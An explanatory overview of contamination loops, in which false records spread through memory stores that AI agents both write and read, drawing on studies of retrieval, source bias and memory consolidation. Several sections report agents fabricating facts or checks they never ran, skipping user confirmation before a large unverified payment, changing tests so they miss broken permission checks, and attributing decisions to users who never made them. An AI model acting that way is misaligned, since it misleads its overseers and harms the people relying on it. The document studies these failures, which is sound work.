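# Contamination loops in knowledge bases that AI agents both write and read

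## Stores that agents both write to and read from

A contamination loop is a cycle in which false information spreads through a collection of text that AI agents both read and add to. One agent writes a false entry. A second agent finds it, relies on it and writes another entry that repeats the claim. A third agent then finds two entries making the claim instead of one. Nobody has to intend this, and the first mistake can be small. The conditions for these loops are now common because software companies give their coding agents shared memories, and agents also publish on sites that other agents search.

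### Agents, records and stores

An agent is a large language model that carries out tasks with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a repeating cycle. The model plans how to make progress, uses a tool (to run a program, edit a file or search a database, for example), observes the outcome and plans again. Surrounding software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as text. The model keeps no memory from one task to the next, so whatever an agent works out during a task is lost afterward unless it is written down.

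A store is any collection of text that agents can search, and a record is one entry in it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "collection" for a store, which may be the entire web, a company's files or one person's papers, and "document" for a record, which may be as short as a paragraph.

The records that agents write tend to be short. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, gives an example from the shared memory of its Copilot agents. An agent reviewing a code change notices that the same version number appears in three files, and stores a record with four fields. The subject is "API version synchronization", the fact is that the version must match in all three places, the citations give each file and line number, and the reason is that a mismatch can cause failures. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, defines a record more formally,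 with an identifier, the content, the agent that owns it, who may see it, the sources and earlier records it derives from, an optional trust label and any other metadata. Much of this information describes the record's history, which a search of the content alone ignores. Such a search may return a record on the right topic whose source somebody has already marked as untrustworthy.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects a store to a model. Software fetches a few records that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Jurafsky and Martin give three reasons for doing this: models produce plausible falsehoods when they answer from training alone, they lack information from private documents, and they lack information from after their training date. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented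 Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and trained their system with five or ten of them per question. They considered the store's plain text an advantage because people could read it and update it by editing. Agents can now edit such stores too, so what they write can later be retrieved as model input.

### How a search picks its records

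A large store holds far more than a model can usefully read at once, so the search scores each candidate record by how well it matches the query and passes on only the k highest, where k is chosen by the system's designers. In tests reported in *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, the AI company Anthropic found that 20 passages worked better than five or ten, but it warns that more text can also distract a model.

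Keyword search scores a record by the words it shares with the query, and gives rare words more weight. The usual weight for a word is log10(N/df), where N is the number of records in the store and df is the number that contain the word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in only one play and has a weight of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and has a weight of 0. BM25, the most common scoring formula, also adjusts for the length of the record and gives each repetition of a word less weight than the last. At a typical setting, ten occurrences of a word in a record of average length add only about twice as much to the score as one occurrence.

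Embedding search is meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network converts each record into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same kind of network converts the query, and the search returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A query about "slow replies" can therefore find a record about "high latency" even though they share no words. Embedding search is weaker at matching exact strings. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may return general material on error codes and miss the one page that contains that code.

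Neither keyword search nor embedding search is reliably better. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, tested both on finding the file that a described code change would affect. When one change was described in the code's own terms, keyword search ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. The developer's original title for the same change contained "DOC" and "docs", so keyword search favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked it first. None of the methods the researchers tried could predict which search would do better on a given query, but merging the two rankings beat either alone. Many systems therefore run both.

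Some stores don't use this kind of ranking. GitHub described the first version of its store as loading a project's most recent memories at the start of each session. In all these cases, selection depends on similarity to the query or on recency, so a true record and a false one are about equally likely to be selected if they cover the same subject in similar words and are of similar age.

### The loop in five steps

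With these parts in place, the loop runs as follows.

1. An agent works on a task and comes to some conclusion.
2. The agent writes the conclusion into a store as a record.
3. The store indexes the record, which means computing the word counts or embeddings that later searches will compare with queries.
4. Another agent, with a task of its own, runs a search and receives the record among its top k.
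5. That agent acts on what it has read and writes a new record based on it, which takes the process back to step 3.

When the first conclusion is correct, this is how a shared memory should work. In GitHub's illustration, a review agent learns how a project names its log files, a coding agent follows that convention when building a new component, and a third agent uses it to find the right log while helping a developer with a fault. GitHub even encourages the fifth step. It instructs Copilot agents to check a memory against the code it cites and, if the memory is accurate and useful, to store it again so that it counts as recent.

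The same process can carry an error, as in this invented example. A coding agent is connecting a shop's checkout page to the company's billing service, which normally answers in under a second. The service is restarting when the agent makes a test call, so the call fails after five seconds, the limit in the existing code. The agent doesn't know about the restart, so it raises the limit to 30 seconds and tries again. The call succeeds because the service is running again, but the agent writes in the team's memory, "The billing service needs a 30-second timeout."

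A week later, a second agent building a refund program searches for how to call the billing service and finds the note near the top of the results. It sets the limit to 30 seconds and everything works, since a longer limit rarely breaks a call that would otherwise succeed. It then records that the refund program uses "the 30-second timeout that the billing service requires". A third agent finds both records while drafting a guide for new developers, and writes that 30 seconds is the team's standard. A fourth agent, reviewing a developer's code that sets a limit of two seconds, finds three records that agree. It objects to the change and stores a rule that all billing calls should follow the settled practice of 30 seconds.

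An agent whose search returns five records on the subject may now find the claim in four of them, and all four come from a single failed call that the first agent misread. The error causes harm when the billing service hangs. Every program that calls it then waits half a minute before giving up, and customers' requests pile up behind the stalled calls.

Each agent in the example acted fairly reasonably, yet one agent's guess became a team rule. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, says that a convention approved by a project's maintainers has a different status from something an agent inferred in the middle of a task, and that a store that mixes the two can give the inference more authority than it should have.

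### Why organisations share stores anyway

Sharing knowledge can keep agents from solving the same problem again and again. Stack Overflow (2026), the company behind the programmers' question-and-answer site, describes an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a fault that another agent in London solved five minutes earlier. Mozilla.ai makes the same case for its own exchange, *cq*, using the example of the payment company Stripe, which may answer requests that come too often with a code that normally means success and put the error in the body of the reply. An agent that has read this in advance avoids a confusing failure. An O'Reilly article, which recommends one vendor's database as the remedy, describes an agent that repeats work that another agent on its team has finished, but with slightly different settings, so a third agent has to reconcile two inconsistent results.

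There is also evidence that shared memory helps. GitHub compared its agents with and without it in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. Feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% positive with memories and 75% without. These results are a good reason to want a shared memory, but they measure whether developers accepted the work, not how many of the stored memories were true, and a developer might well accept code with a needlessly long timeout.

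### Four kinds of store

How far a false record can spread depends on who can write to the store and who reads it. The narrowest kind of store is one agent's memory. Claude Code, a coding agent, keeps notes for itself on the user's computer, in a separate folder for each project. According to Anthropic's documentation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, into every new session and opens more detailed files when it needs them. Because the same agent writes and reads the notes, a mistaken note can mislead it in later sessions but spreads no further by itself. The error stays until the user or the agent edits or deletes the note.

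A team or company store has many writers and readers inside one organisation. In GitHub's Copilot Memory, for example, only agents working for people with permission to change a project's code can write facts about that project, according to GitHub's documentation. Any user of the memory with access to the project can benefit from those facts, which stay within the project. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a larger system, MemClaw, a commercial service through which fleets of agents write and read common records. In a team or company store, the error in the timeout example can reach every agent on the team, including agents working for people who have never heard of the original task.

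In a public exchange for agents, the readers, and usually the writers, have different owners. On Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened as a trial version in June 2026, agents with different owners search for known fixes and post new ones. Permission to read does not always include permission to write. Any agent can query the public section of Mozilla.ai's *cq exchange*, but at its launch only Mozilla.ai could add to it.

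The open web is the largest of these stores. Anyone can publish on it, with or without an agent's help, and any agent with a search tool can read the result. For example, xAI's Grok model writes the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. The web mixes human and machine writing, often with nothing to distinguish them, and no one administers the whole of it.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents in a similar way, from systems under one organisation, through environments with jointly agreed rules, to open ones with no central authority. They mainly conclude that an organisation can use fewer of the available controls at each stage. The same seems to hold for stores. A company can delete a bad record from its own team memory, but it can only ask for a correction to a website that someone else runs.

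### How the loop differs from retraining

Model collapse is a better-known worry about AI systems that consume their own output, in which developers train new models on text that earlier models generated and the new models lose quality and variety. Model collapse changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. In a contamination loop, the weights stay fixed and only the text the model reads changes.

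An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much a system's answers can depend on the contents of its store. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same trained system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", using a copy of Wikipedia from each date as the store. With the 2016 copy the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and the date did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The researchers rightly presented replacing the store as a convenient way to keep a system up to date, but a model can pick up errors from its store in the same way, such as a wrong timeout.

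*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the loop the deployment-time counterpart of training on generated data and identifies two differences. One is the amount of text involved. Training averages over an enormous body of text, so a single false sentence carries little weight, but an agent reads only the k records that its search returns. The first timeout note might be one of 10,000 records in the team's memory, but if it is the only one about the billing service, it is all the next agent will read on the question.

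The other difference is that the store Chen and colleagues study is append-only. Agents add records and none are ever deleted, so true records can dilute a false one but not remove it. Real stores often allow deletion. Copilot Memory deletes any record that goes unused for 28 days, but the clock may restart each time an agent checks the record and uses it, so a false record could survive as long as it keeps passing the check and agents keep using it. Deletion takes effect at the next search, without retraining. However, deleting the first agent's note about the billing service would leave the other three in place.

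## How false records get written without an attacker

Attackers can plant false records, but a contamination loop can also begin with an honest agent. In the timeout example, an agent misread a failed call and wrote down its guess. Agents also write bad records in less obvious ways, sometimes starting from information that was true.

The benchmark *HaluMem* (2025) measures errors at three points in an agent's memory system: when it extracts information from a conversation, when it updates what it has stored, and when it answers a question. *MemGuard* (2026) divides bad writes into those with no basis in the conversation and those that infer too much from loosely related evidence.

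Five studies and one first-hand account, all from 2026, support dividing honest write errors into finer categories. An agent may invent or misread a fact, or record its own mistake as advice. It may write down a rule more broadly than the user meant it, or store one user's convention where it will mislead an agent working for someone else. It may also make an accurate record less precise by rewriting it, or attribute a decision to someone who didn't make it.

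### Mistakes about what happened

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, to find out where errors begin. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to answer questions using tools such as a web browser. Claude, an AI model, read the full log of each run and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

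In 26% of the runs, that error was a fabrication: an agent asserted a fact or search result it had never obtained, or a check it had never run. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation already in its input. Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest group, at 42%. Most of the rest came from faulty tools or garbled handoffs between agents.

The errors tended to begin early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. Agents then reused the mistaken belief at a median of five recorded points, or hops (range two to eight), before the run failed. Often, one agent formed the belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

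In 68 of the 95 runs, the log already held evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these attempts fully removed the mistaken belief.

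The researchers followed single runs, not stores, so they didn't measure how many false beliefs end up as records. But the agents rarely corrected their false beliefs, and an agent that still holds one at the end of a task will probably put it in its notes. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because nobody has checked the AI model's categories against human judgments, although the starting point it chose was within one step of a human-labelled mistake in 59% of the runs that had such labels. The researchers also looked only at failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents make errors overall.

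An agent may also notice that something went wrong during a task, reflect on the task afterward, and store a lesson that endorses its own error. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap.

The paper's example of such a trap is an invented case about travel certificates. An agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a certificate, which the rules forbid, and the payment fails. The agent decides that it took its steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try again. A later agent that follows this advice will attempt the same forbidden payment. The definition of a trap excludes an accurate note that the payment failed, as well as an error that first appeared while the agent was writing the lesson.

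Zhu and colleagues asked three people to judge stored lessons from simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Every task had at least one failed attempt, and the judges did not know which method had produced each lesson. When an agent reflected on a single attempt of its own, 22% of the lessons it stored were traps. The rate was 16% for ReasoningBank, an existing method that learns from attempts a model has judged to be successes or failures, and 11% for a version that compares four attempts at the same task. It was 5% with the researchers' remedy, in which other models review each lesson before it is stored.

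The researchers also tested how much these traps affect later work. They chose new tasks for which the search had returned a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent made the target error in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with the lesson corrected. The bad lesson made the error more common on these tasks, but the agent often made it without the lesson too. That may be part of the problem, since an agent inclined to make a mistake seems unlikely to object to a lesson that recommends it. These are selected cases, and the researchers do not report how many different tasks the 60 runs covered or how many lessons the judges read for each method.

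### True statements applied too widely

An accurate record of what happened can still be wrong about where it applies. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

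An AI judge rated the scope of each instruction and of the resulting note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes by five Claude models, 93% were broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels. The share of notes that stated a standing rule ranged from 69% to 94% across the Claude models, but was only 15% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

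One user said Claude Sonnet 4.6 could delete some benchmark results without asking for confirmation, and the model wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, the user asked for a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the note, the agent questioned the request and never applied the configuration in ten runs. With the note, it applied the configuration without comment in all ten.

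Liang and colleagues found the same pattern across 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the kind of task. The effect was much smaller for Claude Fable 5, which reached about 5% on the tasks where it should have asked the user.

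Agents can likewise apply a procedure beyond the cases it suits. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code that they could not change. In their notes, they often recorded some version of the rule that when a test conflicts with the code, the agent should update the test. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

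In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs with no memory. The rate was below 1% when the researchers supplied full transcripts of the earlier repairs instead of the notes. All five Claude models hid more faults with notes than with transcripts. This suggests that much of the harm came from condensing the experience into a rule, since the transcripts described the same repairs.

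The researchers designed every later task to fall outside the note's proper scope and loaded the note automatically. Their results therefore show how strongly an over-broad note can affect an agent, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

In those experiments, each note affected later work for the same user. A shared store can also carry one user's convention to an agent working for someone else. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two systems that used GPT-4o, a fairly old model. In one, an agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital data and stored each question with its code. In the other, an agent worked in a simulated Slack workplace chat and could see its earlier conversations with every user.

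The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the person who introduced them. They paired each one with up to three tasks from a later user that the agent could complete correctly without the convention in memory. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the outcome for the later user.

The conventions fell into three types. Some changed the meaning of a term. One user wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests on a dashboard, and a later user who asked for the five most frequent lab tests got a list that included cultures. Others changed how the agent processed or presented data. One user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed a number got "nonzero" when the answer was 1. The rest changed the steps the agent followed. One user wanted a medical procedure counted only once per patient, and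 the agent did the same for a later user who wanted every occurrence counted.

| Data | Meaning of terms | Processing of data | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital data | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| eICU hospital data | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Slack workspace | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

Many of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. In the eICU tests, 98% of them were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. For MIMIC-III, 59% were wrong and 41% were missing, as the more complicated database made borrowed code more likely to fail outright.

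The high rates partly reflect the experiment's design. The hospital agent's memory held just five records, its search returned four of them, and the researchers made the later question resemble the one that contained the convention, so the agent was very likely to see the misleading record. An agent using a company store with thousands of records might see such a record much less often, although users in the same company also tend to ask similar questions.

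### Records that lose their detail or their author

In many memory systems, a model rewrites the agent's existing lessons after each task to combine them with the new experience. This process, called consolidation, saves space and can turn several experiences into general advice, but each rewrite can also drop something important.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then worked through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions supplied, and updated its lessons after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that the model failed, but the body gives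 46%, which is closer to the plotted result.)

When the model updated its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The damage here therefore came from revising the lessons one puzzle at a time, not from summarising itself. An agent in use would also normally gain experience one task at a time.

The researchers then ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time without memory. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. By then, the model failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. The drop of 20 percentage points in average accuracy is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the fall from 100% on the original 19 puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model solved them all.

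More capable models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their memories, including inspecting, revising and deleting lessons. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%, while GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and then lost the entire gain. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but stayed above the 40% it scored without memory.

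To find the source of the damage, the researchers changed what GPT-5.4 could do during an update. It scored 43.2% when it could overwrite old lessons and 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not overwrite them. When it could only add lessons, it scored 50.0% if it saw its earlier lessons while writing and 70.0% if it did not. With the original experiences and no summaries, it scored 76.6%.

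The difference between 50.0% and 70.0% is especially relevant to contamination loops. The model couldn't alter its earlier lessons in either condition, but seeing them made its new lessons less useful. A single agent was therefore carrying errors from its old records into its new ones, even though it had correct solutions to work from.

Zhang, the lead author, reproduces some of the damaged lessons on a companion web page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. One began as a method for recolouring the largest object in a grid, and its first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. By the fiftieth round, the lesson referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which leaves a reader to guess which attribute matters. Another lesson, from a simulated science laboratory, suggested a heat source for tasks that change the state of a substance,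 although many of those tasks require cooling.

A record can also name the wrong person as the source of a decision. The evidence for this is one person's report, *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026). Philip Ward was reading an agent's reasoning as it worked when he saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent wasn't sure where the line had come from, and Ward concluded that an earlier agent had written it. He stopped the current agent and told it his actual decision, and it corrected the document.

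Ward writes that this has happened a few times, but he gives no count and no logs, so the cause remains uncertain. He attributes it to agents' habit of describing joint work with phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved". Another agent summarising a conversation written that way could plausibly record the first agent's proposal as the user's decision. Ward caught this case only because he happened to be watching, and he worries that later agents will defer to such a record even when the decision is plainly bad.

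### What a later reader could detect

Over-broad rules are the easiest of these errors to suspect from the record alone, because the wording shows how broad they are. A rule against asking for confirmation looks doubtful if it mentions no particular task. Sometimes the record also includes the situation that prompted the rule. One Opus 4.7 note prohibited asking for confirmation before irreversible actions in general, but it also recorded that the user had been talking about deleting a scheduled job.

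Reading the notes does not reliably show which ones are dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that notes rated at or below the middle of the scale for breadth of scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. An agent can infer a broad rule from a fairly narrow note.

A reader can recognise one user's convention only if the record keeps the wording that marks it as local. Phrases such as "for our clinical dashboard" are a useful clue, although GPT-4o often carried the convention over anyway. Yang and colleagues tried using a model to remove such conventions before storage. In one case, the model deleted a user's request for the absolute value of a change in a patient's respiration but left the code written for it. The record now looked harmless unless a reader examined the code, and a later user who needed the signed change got 26 instead of −1.

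Repeated summarising sometimes leaves a lesson visibly vague. An agent can tell that "a numeric attribute" is too vague to act on, but it cannot recover the missing detail from the lesson. A missing condition is harder to notice, because the advice to use a heat source seems complete without it.

A record may show no sign that its facts were invented or misread. A missing source is a reason for doubt, but many true records lack one. Self-confirmation traps are also hard to identify without outside information. The judges who worked with Zhu and colleagues labeled them using the task instructions, the relevant rules, the logs of the attempts and the responses from the tools. An agent that already knew the rule on travel certificates could reject the lesson about reordering the steps, but it would find no reason to do so in the lesson itself.

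False attribution is just as hard to detect. The sentence "Phil decided" looks the same whether or not he did, so checking it requires asking him or reading a log of his instructions.

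## Why agent-written records are retrieved and believed

A false record affects another agent's work only if it ranks high enough in a search for the agent to retrieve it and the agent then relies on it. Experiments suggest that model-written text often ranks well in search, and that agents tend to follow what they retrieve even when it is wrong.

### From the store to the answer

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured the share of model-written documents at three stages. The pool contamination rate is the share among all the documents available for a question, the exposure contamination rate is the share among the top ten search results, and the citation contamination rate is the share among the documents that the final answer cites. All three rates count every model-written document as contamination, even if it is completely accurate.

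The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries. For each question, they gathered ten web pages through Google, then added one synthetic page in each of 20 rounds, so the pool grew to 30 pages, two-thirds of them synthetic. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote each synthetic page by merging a random selection of the original ten. The researchers instructed it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), the craft of making pages rank well, and to include rare keywords from the originals.

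The keyword formula BM25 and GPT-5-nano each ranked the pages. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from the results, and the more capable GPT-5-mini compared it with the known answer.

| Synthetic share of pool | Ranking method | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keyword | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0% | Model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | Keyword | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
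| 33% | Model | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | Keyword | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 50% | Model | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | Keyword | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| 67% | Model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results. That left two original pages in the top ten, instead of the just over three expected if the rankings had favoured neither kind. Answer accuracy hardly changed. The rankings clearly favoured synthetic pages, although most of the 80% came from how many of them were in the pool.

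Yu and colleagues call this process retrieval collapse and divide it into two stages. In the first, good synthetic text comes to dominate the search results while the answers still seem sound. In the second, poor or malicious text also enters the results. To test the second stage, the researchers had a model draft engaging pages without seeing the originals, then replace facts with plausible but wrong ones. When these misleading pages made up 67% of the pool, they accounted for 19% of the top ten results under keyword ranking, down from 24% when they were half the pool. Under the model's ranking, they accounted for less than 0.1%. Answers almost never cited them, although accuracy under keyword ranking fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

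The experiment doesn't establish that search filters out falsehoods, because the optimised pages had two advantages that the misleading pages lacked. They drew on pages that Google already ranked highly for the question, and they borrowed those pages' rare words. A false page written with the same attention to keywords might have ranked much higher, but the experiment didn't include one.

Agents' records are probably more like the optimised pages. An agent that has just read several records on a subject tends to reuse their words, which the next agent is also likely to search for. In the timeout example, the note about the refund program mentions both "timeout" and "billing service", so it matches the next query about as well as the note it came from.

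### Whether search favours model-written text

Agent-written records may also have a more general advantage in retrieval. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, reported that embedding search tends to rank a model-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, which they called source bias. A 2024 workshop version of the paper attributes this bias to model-written passages having a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes them easier to match with a query.

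Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated how a store of text could change as language models retrieve from it and add to it. The researchers began with human-written text and took 200 questions from each of four collections. Five language models answered the questions from their own knowledge, and the researchers added these answers to the store. In each later round, the models answered the same questions again with the help of retrieved text, and their new answers went into the store too.

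After the first addition, model-written text made up 20% to 58% of the top five keyword search results, depending on the collection. With one embedding model, BGE-Base, the share was 81% to 86%. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every collection.

That decline could have causes other than bias. The models wrote their texts to answer the exact questions in the test, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the texts may have been more relevant than a general encyclopedia passage. The number of texts also matters. If each of the five models added one text per question in each round, they had written 50 for each question by the end, just enough to fill the list.

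In a cleaner test, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compares human-written passages with model rewrites of them, so that the passages differ only in who wrote them. Xion and Nejdl reproduced the bias in four embedding models, but noticed that all four had gone through the same kind of training. Embedding models are often trained in two stages, first on large amounts of text without relevance labels, and then on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, very often those in MS MARCO.

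The second stage, training on MS MARCO, reversed the embedding model Contriever's bias on queries about scientific claims. Before it, Contriever ranked the human version of a correct passage first for 27.7% of queries and the rewritten version first for 22.7%. Afterward, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The training text also mattered. On a set of general questions, Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the rewrite first for 14.6% after training on human-written passages from that set. After training on the rewrites instead, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Developers who train search models on web text could therefore strengthen the bias toward rewrites without meaning to, as more of the web becomes synthetic.

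Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 embedding models on 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured synthetic text on all 14 datasets, although not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight, which included several general-purpose models, gave mixed results. Synthetic passages in these datasets are often shorter, but the five models still favoured them when the researchers lengthened them.

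Embedding models may favor model-written text because of the labels they are trained on. In the MS MARCO dataset, the passages that people marked as relevant are on average more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Model-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. An embedding model that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will give model-written text a higher score, regardless of its content.

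To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the passages that an embedding model learned to reject. In one version, all of these were passages that people had marked as relevant to some other query, so the accepted and rejected passages had much the same style. The average bias towards synthetic text was about three-quarters smaller than with the standard method, but the search was also less accurate. The researchers call relevance labels a plausible contributor to the bias, not its only cause.

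Researchers disagree more about predictability, which they usually measure as perplexity. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that embedding models overrate low-perplexity text and that this causes source bias. They had a model rewrite the same documents with different amounts of randomness. The more predictable versions got higher relevance scores. For the one embedding model they highlight, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in three datasets. They then estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores for six embedding models on three datasets, and found it negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases.

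That estimate assumes that authorship affects a passage's score only through perplexity. If model-written text has other traits that raise its score, the estimate will include their effect too. Xion and Nejdl tested the role of perplexity more directly by comparing pairs of matched passages. The more predictable passage scored higher only about half the time, and just 42% of the time for Contriever on scientific claims. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score. Predictability therefore seems to explain little of the bias, and the evidence for training as a cause is stronger.

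Source bias therefore depends on the store operator's choice of embedding model. It matters most where agents' records sit beside human writing, as in a company wiki, where an agent's mistaken summary might outrank the engineer's document that the agent misread. In a team memory that only agents write to, every record has the same advantage, so the bias cannot help a false record outrank a true one.

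### When a record conflicts with what the model knows

How an agent uses a retrieved record depends on the model as well as the record. Chen, He and colleagues describe an answer as the product of the instructions, the question, the retrieved documents and the knowledge that the model acquired in training. The last two can disagree, as when a model has learned that one person is president of Peru and then retrieves a page that names another.

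RAG is useful only if the model usually accepts the retrieved text, as the system in the world leaders experiment mostly did. The same tendency leads it to accept false records. How often an agent repeats a falsehood also depends on the share of its retrieved records that contain it, a relationship called the copy function.

An agent may notice an error when a record conflicts with what the model learned in training. If a record says that water boils at 50°C at sea level, the agent has good reason to doubt it. But much of what agents store is private or local, such as how one company's billing service behaves, and the model learned almost nothing about it in training. An agent that finds the note about a 30-second timeout can check it only against a general sense that 30 seconds is rather long.

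This may partly explain why the answers in the retrieval collapse experiment rarely cited the misleading pages. The questions were about public facts, so GPT-5-nano may have known enough to reject some false claims. The other search results may also have contradicted them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Neither safeguard would do much to help an agent that retrieves a single false note about its own company's software.

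### How closely agents follow past records

Agents also retrieve examples of earlier work, which can influence them more directly than retrieved facts do. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that stored each task with their own solution and retrieved similar tasks as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path from driving data, and one identified types of attack on networked devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and fairly weak model.

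The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but the agent also tends to reproduce a wrong one and may then store the mistake again.

The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed successfully.

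| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, even though storing everything gave them thousands of extra examples. The network agent's performance hardly changed. Storing only the examples a model approved helped the hospital agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with its starting examples alone.

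To find out whether errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored solutions with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better than in the original run. The gap between the two runs widened when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval, as would be expected from a contamination loop. When it stored only solutions that matched the known answer, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks. In another test, the researchers added errors to the starting examples and let the agent store nothing new. Its performance still dropped quickly, so bad records can do damage even before any agent writes them back.

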